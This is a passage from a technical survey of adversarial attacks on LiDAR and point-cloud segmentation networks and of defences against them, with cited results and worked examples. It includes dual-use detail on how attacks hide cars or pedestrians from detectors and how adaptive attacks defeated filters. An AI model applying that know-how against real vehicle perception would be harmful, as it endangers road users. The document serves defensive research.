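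Networks can also use location as a shortcut. *Enhancing explainability of deep learning models for point cloud analysis* (Matrone, Paolanti and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Verburg on catenary arches, the frames that hold the wires above railway tracks. PointNet++ recognised their parts mainly by position, and replacing a part with one of a different shape made little difference. Streets have similar regularities, such as cars on the road and buildings beside it. A network that relies on them would do well on ordinary scans but badly on objects in unusual places.

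In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) combined saliency maps across KITTI and nuScenes scenes to find which parts of an object matter most to LiDAR detectors. They then simulated attacks on one-degree-wide slices of the scan. Disturbing the 20 most salient slices hid 96.6% of nearby cars on nuScenes, compared with 73% to 78% for earlier methods that did not use saliency. Maps made with one detector also worked against another. You et al. concluded that detectors draw most of their evidence from a few regions.

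The size of the objects weakens that conclusion. Attacking three slices hid 97.0% of pedestrians, but a person half a metre wide at 10 m covers only about three slices. A slice's score also depends on all the points inside it, so slices with many points probably tend to rank high. The attack may work partly because it disturbs most of the object. Comparing it with an attack on the slices that contain the most points would show how much the saliency map adds.

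### Far from the training data

Training adjusts the decision boundary only where there are training scans. Elsewhere, the fitted weights still determine a boundary, but no data has corrected it. The network still assigns one of its known classes there, and may do so with high confidence. If the two highest logits are 2 and 1 and the other classes are negligible, the first class has a probability of 73%. If both logits grow in proportion to the distance from the training data, they are 20 and 10 at ten times the distance, and the probability is 99.995%.

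Goodfellow and colleagues compared such networks to a "Potemkin village", a convincing front that fails when someone looks behind it. High confidence on altered inputs fits this description. Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks on PointNet succeeded 79.6% of the time, and the network gave the wrong class an average probability of 97.0%. In the earlier example, a network made a similar mistake without an attacker when it labelled an armchair "road".

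If distance from the data is the main cause of the weakness, attacks that have to stay close to the data should mostly fail. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tested this on an artificial visual task with a known correct boundary. Restricting attacks to the manifold, the set of images that the task could produce, reduced errors by 90%. The remaining errors mostly lay near the correct boundary, where people also found the images difficult.

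The attack by Liu and colleagues that kept every point on the object's surface is a rough equivalent for point clouds. The table compares its success rates with those of the unrestricted ten-step attack.

| | Unrestricted | On the surface | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, 40 classes | 90.1% | 26.0% | 71% |
| PointNet++, 40 classes | 96.4% | 24.5% | 75% |
| PointNet, 16 distinct classes | 74.2% | 4.3% | 94% |
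| PointNet++, 16 distinct classes | 92.2% | 4.6% | 95% |

The results resemble those of Kindermans and Staats. Most errors disappear, and very few remain when the classes are easy to tell apart. With larger budgets, the attack's success rate on the 40 classes levelled off at 30% to 40%. These rates may be too low because the attack confined each point to one small triangle of the surface instead of letting it move across the whole object.

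### Do attacks always leave the training distribution?

Some researchers would argue that adversarial examples always lie outside the training distribution. The surface attack does not settle whether they do, because it keeps the object's shape but makes some areas denser than others, while the training program sampled every surface evenly. A point cloud can therefore lie exactly on a chair's surface and still be unlike any chair in the training data.

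For LiDAR, the answer depends on whether "outside" refers to single points or to the whole scan. In the example with 500 points, suppose the attacker can move points only along their beams, as real ranging noise does. If the gradients point in random directions, shifts of about 1.6 cm close the gap. This is half the sensor's ordinary noise, so no single point looks unusual. But the scan as a whole is extremely unlikely, because noise would have to change the gap by 2, ten times its typical effect, to close it by chance.

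Placed objects are a clearer counterexample to the claim that attacked scans always fall outside the training distribution. When Zhu and colleagues put cardboard and road signs beside a parked car, the sensor recorded a real scene. The arrangement was probably rare in the training data, but roads do contain cardboard and signs. The claim holds only if any rare combination counts as outside the distribution, but then it is true of nearly every scan, attacked or not, and explains very little.

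### Noise and attacks at the same boundary

Errors under random noise may have the same source as errors under attack. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound for a simple artificial dataset that relates the error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer, Ford and colleagues, 2019) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that the two kinds of error are linked in image classifiers.

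The link is easiest to see when the boundary is flat. If it lies at distance d, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves every coordinate, the chance of crossing the boundary is

error rate = Φ(−d / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, d is 0.18 m. With σ = 3 cm, noise changes the label about once in a billion scans. With σ = 10 cm, it does so 3.7% of the time, and with 30 cm, 28%. An error rate of 3.7% looks fairly harmless, but it implies that chosen shifts of 8 mm per point are enough to change the label.

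To be safe from every attack that moves each point by up to 10 cm, this point would need to be 0.1 × √500 = 2.2 m from the decision boundary. Noise with σ = 10 cm would then essentially never change its label. Therefore, if a network's boundary is roughly flat and it makes visible errors under noise, it cannot be safe from attacks of the same size.

This also explains why training on noise gives so little protection. Such training can push the boundary out to several σ, but a deliberate attack reaches much farther. On digits altered with FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues' ordinary network had an error rate of 89.4%. Training with random noise gave error rates of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on attacked images gave 17.9%. According to the appendix of the 2019 paper, networks trained on noise still had many errors around most test images.

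Noise tests and gradient attacks on LiDAR networks have used different settings, so their results can be compared only roughly. On SemanticKITTI, Cylinder3D withstood random shifts much better than MinkowskiNet but did worse under PGD with each network's own gradients. When each network faced the most damaging attack from any source, Cylinder3D did slightly better, which matches the ranking under random shifts. Two networks are far too few to confirm a link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks, but the results suggest that a network that does badly under noise and well under a gradient attack needs to be tested with a stronger attack.

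### Pooling, projection and cell edges

Some of the weakness comes from how a network represents the scan. One added point can set the maximum in a pooling step, projecting the scan onto an image puts surfaces that are far apart side by side, and a tiny shift can move a point into another grid cell. If these operations are an important cause, changing them should change how much an attack harms the segmentation, even with the same training data.

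The max-pooling explanation has the best direct evidence from point clouds. Sun and colleagues more than doubled PointNet's accuracy under PGD attacks by replacing its max pooling. In the comparison of six segmentation networks, the two that take no maximum over points were the most resistant to attacks that used each network's own gradients to add points.

*Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) provides another example with object classifiers. CurveNet, which groups points along curves, was 63.9% accurate when PGD moved points but only 0.4% accurate when the attack added 100 points. DGCNN showed the opposite pattern, with 7.5% accuracy when points were moved and 25.7% when they were added. Both networks learned from the same objects, so the training data alone cannot explain the reversal.

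These operations are not the whole cause either, because attacks fool image classifiers, which have no voxels or projected scans, and logistic regression, which has no pooling.

### Features that do not follow the surface

Alonso and colleagues propose that the network is vulnerable because its features do not follow the geometry of an object's surface. Two samples of the same chair with slightly different points should produce nearly the same features. If the network stretches some directions along the surface much more than others, a small shift in a stretched direction can change the label.

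They measure this distortion with the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each feature changes as the input moves:

μ = σ_max(J) / σ_min(J).

Here σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest factors by which J stretches a small movement. If a 1 cm movement changes the features by 0.1 in the most sensitive direction and by 0.005 in the least sensitive, μ is 20. A network equally sensitive in all directions would have μ = 1.

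To test the idea, they gave each point 17 additional numbers, Φ, that describe the curvature and density around it. They also trained the network on pairs of slightly different versions of each object, X and X′, with the penalty

D(f(X), f(X′)) / (‖Φ(X) − Φ(X′)‖² + c).

D measures the difference between the two predictions, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is large when the predictions differ but the local geometry is nearly the same. The table gives the average accuracy over five networks and eight attacks on ModelNet40.

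| Training | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.0% |
| Additional geometric numbers only | 47.1% |
| Penalty only | 53.8% |
| Both | 67.1% |

The geometric numbers alone had almost no effect, so the improvement depends on training for consistent predictions. This fits the proposed cause but does not prove it. Alonso and colleagues report accuracy but not μ, so it is unclear whether the distortion fell. They also created X′ by rotating the object slightly and adding Gaussian noise, which moves points off the surface, so the networks may only have become less sensitive to noise. Training with the same pairs but without the geometric denominator would help separate the two possibilities.

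Results were weaker on the real scanned objects in ScanObjectNN, where PGD with a limit on each coordinate still reduced average accuracy to 12%, compared with 3% after ordinary training. Under attacks computed on other networks, two of the five classifiers were less accurate with the new method than without it. PointMLP's accuracy, for example, fell from 18.3% to 8.2%.

Liu and colleagues' surface attack is also evidence against this as the main cause. Keeping points on the surface removed 71% to 95% of the successes, so most of the damage came from moving points off it. If networks were weakest along the surface, most of the attacks should still have succeeded. None of these experiments tested the idea on a LiDAR scan, where a distant car may have too few points to estimate its curvature.

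### Telling the causes apart

Several of these explanations can be true together. A network can learn a fragile feature such as height, respond to it almost linearly and take its maximum across points. The link to noise then follows from how close the decision boundary is to the input, whatever the cause of that closeness. Ilyas and colleagues say that fragile features do not rule out other causes.

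Researchers disagree most clearly about whether an attack exploits patterns in the data or accidents of one network's weights. Crawford and colleagues devised a test for images. They trained four more copies of a network from different starting weights, attacked the original network, and compared the copies' outputs on the images before and after the attack. If the copies' outputs change too, the attack has probably altered a feature that all of them learned, but if they barely change, it has probably found a blind spot of one network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

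The successful attacks exploited both bugs and shared features. With a budget of 1/255 of the brightness range, 64% of them changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Attacks with small budgets therefore exploited many bugs, while those with larger budgets mostly altered shared features. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss, made bugs much rarer but left the shared features as fragile as before.

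A similar experiment on street scans could distinguish more of the causes. Researchers could train several copies of MinkowskiNet on SemanticKITTI and attack one by shifting points slightly along the laser beams, using a method that does not depend on the gradient through cell edges. If the attack fails on the other copies, it probably exploits a bug. If it works on them but fails when the whole voxel grid moves by half a cell, cell edges are the more likely cause, provided that moving the grid does not affect the segmentation of clean scans. If the attack still works on the other copies and after the grid moves, the researchers could train a new network on the altered scans with the attacker's labels. Good accuracy on unaltered street scans would be strong evidence that the attack used fragile but real features of the data.

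## Defences and how they held up

Researchers began building defences long before they agreed on what makes these networks vulnerable. Most defences either clean the scan before the network reads it or train the network to handle altered scans. Several seemed strong until they were tested against attacks that targeted the defence and the network together.

### Removing outliers and refilling the cloud

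Many early attacks left points floating just off an object's surface. *DUP-Net* (2018) deletes such points and then restores the lost density. For each point, the program computes the average distance to its k nearest neighbours,

d_i = (1/k) Σ_j ‖x_i − x_j‖,

and deletes the point if d_i is at least μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud. A second network then adds new points between the remaining ones.

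In a 2020 study of adaptive attacks, which attackers design with the defence in mind, Sun and colleagues used ModelNet40 to test DUP-Net, which deletes outlying points. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced an undefended PointNet to 0% accuracy, but with DUP-Net in front the accuracy was 84.5%. The DUP-Net paper had counted the lack of a gradient through the deletion step as an advantage. Sun and colleagues recorded which points survived the deletion at each step of the attack and followed the gradient through those points alone, which reduced accuracy to 0%. This adaptive attack needed about twice the total displacement, but the altered objects still looked almost the same to a person. PGD left 5.4% accuracy with a budget of 0.01 on coordinates from −1 to 1, probably because such small shifts create few outliers.

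Compact groups of added points are also difficult for this filter, since each point in a group has close neighbours. Against small added objects, accuracy was 68.4% with DUP-Net and 92.4% with random point deletion. But random deletion can lower accuracy on clean data. In *APC* (2026), a study of object classifiers, it reduced DGCNN's clean accuracy from 90.1% to 79.3%.

Outlier removal is even harder on a street scan. On a surface facing the HDL-64E, a typical point's two nearest neighbours (k = 2) are 3 cm away at 10 m and 15 cm away at 50 m. If the mean distance over the scan is 4 cm, the standard deviation 5 cm and α = 1.1, the program deletes every point whose neighbours are at least 9.5 cm away on average. It would delete the points on a real person at 50 m but keep a false point 5 cm in front of a nearby wall. A threshold that grows with distance would keep the person but could also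 keep more false points far away. IF-Defense, a later method described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), also spaces the remaining points evenly, which suits CAD models better than scans whose density falls with distance.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training includes the attack in the training itself. It looks for the weights θ that give the lowest loss after the worst permitted change:

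min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ∈S} L(x + δ, y, θ) ].

S is the set of permitted changes, and E is the average over the training data. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so training approximates it with a few steps of PGD. With seven steps, each weight update takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

An adversarially trained network usually does worse on clean inputs. Sun and colleagues adversarially trained PointNet with three kinds of pooling and attacked it with 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD).

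| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |

An ordinarily trained PointNet in the same study labelled 88.3% of clean objects correctly. The best version of the study's proposed sorted pooling reached 47.0% accuracy under PGD attack.

In 2022, Zhou, Lei and colleagues, in *Towards Improving the Anti-attack Capability of the RangeNet++*, tried a related approach on street scans. They added six channels to the range image, which describe the angles between small triangles around each pixel and so the shape of the surface. They also trained the network on images in which each pixel p_i became

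p_i + α · (1/8) Σ_j (p_j − p_i),

where p_j are its eight neighbours and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1, each pixel becomes the average of its neighbours, so the alteration is a blur. At the edge of a car 10 m away, a pixel with three neighbours on a building at 18 m would move to 11.5 m with α = 0.5.

| SemanticKITTI mIoU | Clean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| RangeNet++ | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| With shape channels | 41.2% | 31.7% |
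| With shape channels and altered training images | 40.5% | 40.1% |

The defence in the last row appears almost complete, with almost no downside, against a blur that Zhou and colleagues used in both training and testing. This blur uses neither the network's gradient nor the true labels, so it is far from the worst change in the min-max formula. The result shows that a network can learn to handle a known distortion, but it is little evidence of protection against an attacker who chooses a different one.

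### Adversarial training that hid the gradient

*PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022), published at a conference as *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition* (2023), found a more basic difficulty with adversarial training for point clouds. It compared gradient-based attacks with two black-box attacks, SPSA and Nattack, which use the network's outputs on many slightly changed inputs to estimate a useful direction in which to change the input. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40 after adversarial training, with a budget of 0.05. PCT is a transformer for point clouds, and AutoAttack is a stronger relative of PGD that sets its own step sizes.

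| | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | SPSA | Nattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.8% | 52.1% | 40.5% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| DGCNN | 90.6% | 67.4% | 56.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| PCT | 89.7% | 51.3% | 47.2% | 11.4% | 6.5% |

DGCNN is the most robust of the three networks against PGD, but a black-box attack reduces its score to 5.4%. Gradient masking explains the apparent robustness of DGCNN and PCT. Both pick each point's nearest neighbours, and the gradient does not reflect how moving a point would change that choice. Masking does not explain PointNet's robustness, because PointNet has no neighbour search and the black-box attacks damaged it less than PGD did. KPConv, RandLA-Net and PointNet++ also choose neighbours, and voxel networks round coordinates to cells, so adversarially trained LiDAR segmentation networks could also seem robust under PGD but fail against other attacks.

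Sun and colleagues proposed purifying the input. Their program adds random noise to the cloud to mask the attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model trained on clean objects to remove the noise step by step. Accuracy on unaltered clouds fell by about five percentage points. Under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks aimed at the classifier alone, six classifiers kept 75% to 81% accuracy, compared with 52% to 74% when IF-Defense was used.

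Sun and colleagues also attacked the purifier and classifier together, using an approximate gradient through the diffusion steps, and accuracy stayed between 74% and 79%. This test is much harder than most defences in this field have faced, but it may still overstate the protection. For DGCNN, Nattack gave 74.4%, lower than the 79.2% under the attack through the purifier, which is again a sign of masking. For PointNet, an attack designed to transfer between networks gave 69.9%, compared with 77.1% under the attack through the purifier. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on masking, but argue that its randomness makes the gradient too hard to recover. They ran the computationally heavy tests on 128 objects, so differences of three or four points could be chance.

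### Checking the scan against physics

Another kind of defence detects scans that could not come from a real scene. Sun and colleagues, in their 2020 work on false echoes, used a filter called CARLO to check for impossible occlusion. It divides each detected box into cells 25 cm wide and computes the share of cells that beams have crossed, which is low for a real car and high for a false one made of a few dozen points.

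Tracing all the beams took about 100 ms per vehicle. CARLO therefore starts with a quicker measure,

g = points behind the box / all points in the directions the box covers.

If 2,000 beams point at a false car and only 60 return false points, the other 1,940 reach the road or buildings behind it, so g, the share of beams that pass through the car, is 0.97. CARLO traces beams only in unclear cases, which reduces the average time to 8.5 ms. At most 0.5% of the detections it rejected were real vehicles, all at least 40 m away.

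The same researchers also built the idea into the detector. Their sequential view fusion first runs a segmentation network on the range image, where the gaps between false points are easy to see, and then gives the detector each point's probability of belonging to a vehicle. False points optimised against Apollo had an average vehicle confidence below 0.08, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles. The defence reduced the success rate of the car-shaped false points to about 2.3%, but it also lowered average precision on moderately difficult cars by two to three points.

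In an adaptive test, the researchers optimised the false points against the segmentation network itself, and the confidence still stayed below 0.2. But this attack could only transform the points as a group, whereas most successful attacks on segmentation search for the best position of each point. It also assumed at most 200 false points. Sun and colleagues concede that about 1,500 well-placed points could pass for a real vehicle, and later attacks on an older sensor exceeded that number.

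The tests covered only added false points, not removed echoes or real objects. CARLO examines only boxes that a detector has already reported, so it cannot detect a car that an attack has hidden. Zhu, Miao and colleagues placed cardboard and road signs beside a parked car. Such objects block beams as any solid object does, so they would pass the check.

### A small purifier for range images

In August 2025, Gkillas and colleagues published a defence made for LiDAR segmentation, in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*. It takes an attacked range image Y_n and looks for a cleaned image Y that solves

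min_Y ½‖Y_n − Y‖² + λR(Y) + μ‖∇_h Y‖².

The first term keeps the result close to the input. R is a penalty learned from data that favours realistic range images, and the last term favours small differences between horizontal neighbours. To solve this, the method introduces a second image B and alternates between two steps:

Y ← Y − η[(Y − Y_n) + b(Y − B) + 2μ∇_hᵀ∇_h Y],

B ← G(Y),

where G is a small convolutional network that removes noise. (The update here follows from the objective. The paper prints the term with B differently.) Suppose an attack has moved a pixel on a flat wall from 10.0 to 10.6 m, both horizontal neighbours are at 10.0 m, and B is 10.1 m. With η = 0.2, b = 1 and μ = 0.5, one step moves the pixel to 10.26 m.

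The smoothing term alone would damage thin objects. A one-pixel-wide pole 10 m from the sensor, with a wall behind it at 18 m, would move 3.2 m towards the wall in a single step. Gkillas and colleagues therefore let training adjust the smoothing filter. They also fix the number of repetitions at five and train them together as one five-stage network, a technique called unrolling. By their count, this network has about 50,000 weights, compared with 4 million in LENet, the network it protects, and 5 million in ATOP, an image purifier they used for comparison.

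The table gives LENet's mIoU on SemanticKITTI under PGD attacks with three limits on how much the image values can change. LENet scores 64.7% on clean input. "Retraining" refers to Zhou and colleagues' method.

| Budget | No defence | Retraining | ATOP | Unrolled purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.1% | 56.4% | 58.7% | 60.9% |
| 6 | 46.9% | 55.7% | 57.4% | 59.3% |
| 9 | 41.7% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 57.5% |

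The purifier recovers about 70% of the lost mIoU here and slightly under 60% on SemanticPOSS, a dataset recorded on a university campus. It recovers less of the loss for cars. With a budget of 6 on SemanticPOSS, the attack lowered the IoU for cars from 78.7% to 41.7%. The purifier raised it to only 54.7%, while retraining raised it to 67.1%. For people, the purifier reached 74.3% and retraining 69.8%. The paper gives no score for clean scans that pass through the purifier, so it is unknown how much the purifier reduces accuracy on them.

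For a road trial, the researchers fitted a car with a 16-beam LiDAR and a Jetson Orin and recorded a 20-minute drive. They had no human labels, so they scored each result against LENet's own labels on the clean scans. An unaltered scan would score 100% without the purifier. With the smallest budget, the attack lowered this agreement to 43.7% and the purifier raised it to 54.1%. The attack was digital, so the trial did not test resistance to a physical attack. The paper also does not report how much delay the purifier adds.

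The attacker in these tests did not know about the purifier. The attack's equations contain only the segmentation network's loss, and the paper reports no attack through both networks, though one would be straightforward because all five stages are ordinary differentiable operations. The PGD attack was also fairly weak. *LiDAR-SHIELD*, by three of the same four researchers, lists the same LENet scores for these budgets alongside results for Square Attack, which did far more damage than PGD under another type of budget. *LiDAR-SHIELD* does not test the purifier against either attack.

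### Guarantees from random noise

The defences above are only as convincing as the attacks they survived. A certificate instead proves that no change below a given size can alter a label. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, extended one such method to segmentation. Their program makes many copies of a point cloud, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each and runs the network on all of them. A point receives its most common label if the probability of that label under noise exceeds a threshold τ. Otherwise the program abstains, which means it gives no label. Every label it does give stays the same under any change δ with

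‖δ‖₂ ≤ R = σΦ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This is the earlier relation between noise errors and a flat boundary, solved for the distance, and here it holds for boundaries of any shape.

The program estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so some labels could pass the threshold by luck. Fischer and colleagues correct for the number of points tested, so all the guarantees for a cloud hold simultaneously with 99.9% probability. They tested a version of PointNet++ that labels the parts of CAD objects, using 2,048 points scaled to a radius of 1 and σ = 0.25.

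| Threshold τ | Guaranteed radius R | Correct labels | No label | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 62% | 32% | 54 s |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | 52% | 44% | 54 s |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 41% | 56% | 497 s |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 20% | 78% | 497 s |

An ordinary network labelled 90% of the points correctly. The radius R limits the combined displacement of all the points. If all 2,048 points move equally, R = 0.17 allows each to move by less than 0.4% of the object's radius.

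Fischer and colleagues did not test full LiDAR scans, where processing time would be a larger problem than the number of points. A network that processes 77 scans per second would need 1.3 seconds for 100 copies, while the sensor produces a scan every tenth of a second. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that a naive version needs too many samples for large images. However, with τ = 0.75 and Fischer and colleagues' strictest correction, 51 agreeing copies are enough to certify a label in a cloud of 2,048 points, and 65 in a scan of 120,000. The same method also certified street photographs with two million pixels.

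The largest problem is the certified radius. If each of 120,000 points may move 5 cm, the combined displacement is 0.05 × √120,000 = 17 m. With τ = 0.75, certifying that radius would take noise with a standard deviation of about 26 m, which would destroy the scan. Even if only 500 nearby points could affect a label, the noise would have to be about 1.7 m, roughly the width of a car. Noise of 10 cm leaves the scan usable but certifies a combined displacement of only 6.7 cm. That covers a single point moving 6.7 cm, but not the whole scan shifting by even a millimetre.

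This guarantee also covers only moved points, as *PointCert* (2023) notes for object classification. PointGuard, another certified method, handles added and removed points by classifying many random samples of the cloud, each small enough that most miss the attacker's points, and taking a vote. But if a street scan of 120,000 points contained 200 false ones, each sample could have only about 400 points for more than half of the samples to miss them all. A sample that small would show almost nothing of a person or a kerb.

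### Robust adaptation to new data

Two studies from 2025 combined robustness with domain adaptation, in which a network learns from labelled scans of one kind and adapts to unlabelled scans of another. Both started from SynLiDAR, a large set of simulated scans.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap-Aware Feature Learning for Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Semantic Segmentation*, altered the scans given to the network after adaptation. They argued that the attack makes the features of different classes overlap. Their method adds a training loss that penalises this overlap. It also stores reliable example features for each class, which the network learns to match. On SemanticPOSS, a MinkowskiNet adapted with an existing method scored 41.1% mIoU on clean scans and 31.9% under PGD. The new method raised the score under attack to 37.8%, with almost no loss on clean scans.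 The "14.3%" improvement in the abstract is the difference between the two methods' relative drops under attack, 22.4% and 8.1%; the gain in mIoU is 5.9 points. On real scans in snow, fog and rain, the method added only a quarter of a point.

Chen and colleagues used only ten-step gradient attacks, and they give the size of each step rather than a limit on the total change. MinkowskiNet's rounding to cells can give such attacks misleading gradients, so the result may partly reflect a weak attack.

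Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Point Cloud Segmentation*, attacked the labelled training scans. They shifted points, distant ones more than near ones, and replaced some labels with the incorrect class that a network scored as most likely. This is training-data poisoning without a hidden trigger. Their defence gives rare classes more weight, because the attack affected them less, and uses a second network to restore the shape of the cloud. The table shows mIoU after adaptation to real scans.

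| Training scans and method | SemanticKITTI | SemanticPOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 32.3% | 40.4% |
| Attacked, no defence | 15.3% | 27.6% |
| Attacked, no defence, more classes selected | 19.9% | 29.3% |
| Attacked, with the defence | 22.5% | 30.3% |

The gains over the undefended network are 7.2 and 2.7 points, smaller than the 11.6 and 9.9 reported in the paper's introduction. A large part of these gains also appears without the defence, when the existing method selects 90% of the classes from the training scans instead of 50%.

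### Cameras, radar and successive scans

A second sensor or a second scan could expose an attack that looks plausible in a single point cloud. Sun and colleagues named combining several sensors as the next step for their 2020 defences. *COMMIT* (2024) extends certification to such combined systems, for changes that affect a whole object or scene. Attacks have fooled combined detectors through the LiDAR alone, so a separate check that raises an alarm when the sensors disagree might work better than letting training determine how much weight each sensor gets. The check would have to tolerate ordinary disagreements, such as when the sun blinds a camera. Radar is a promising third source because laser light does not disturb its radio waves, but its measurements are too coarse to replace point-by-point labels.

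Comparing successive scans should help most against false echoes. A car travelling at 40 km/h moves 1.1 m between scans, so a real parked vehicle should appear that much closer each time. On a sensor with random pulse timing, false points jump back and forth by metres. The comparison should also reveal when a car suddenly vanishes from a place where several earlier scans showed it. A placed object passes this test because it really is there. However, the objects in the study by Zhu, Miao and colleagues became less successful at hiding a car from PointNet as the number of scans grew. An attacker who knew about the check could optimise over longer sequences, and none of the defence studies here measured how well segmentation would then perform.

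### What a sound test needs

The collapse of DUP-Net and of adversarially trained DGCNN suggests four requirements for testing a defence:

1. **An adaptive attack.** The attacker targets the complete system, including any filter or purifier. If a step blocks the gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation, and if a step is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
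2. **A gradient-free attack.** Square Attack, SPSA or Nattack can reveal masking that PGD would miss.
3. **A transfer attack.** Changes computed on several other networks should do less damage than the adaptive attack. If they do more, the adaptive attack is too weak.
4. **One stated budget.** All attacks and all defences face the same limit, in metres for moved points and as a number of points for added or removed ones. Random noise of the same size serves as a baseline.

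A defence should be scored on the most harmful attack against each scan. If three attacks each succeed on 30% of scans, the defence holds on 70% when they succeed on the same scans, but on only 10% when they succeed on entirely different ones. Averaging the three results would give 70% in both cases. Accuracy on clean scans should be reported too, because a defence that deletes every distant point would resist many attacks but be useless on a road.

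None of the defences described here has faced all four tests. The range-image purifier would be a good place to start. Researchers could run PGD through its five stages and LENet together, run Square Attack on the final labels, and apply changes computed on CENet to the purifier's input. They could limit every attack to moving points at most 5 cm along their beams, and recalculate x, y and z from the new range so that each altered pixel remains a point the sensor could record.
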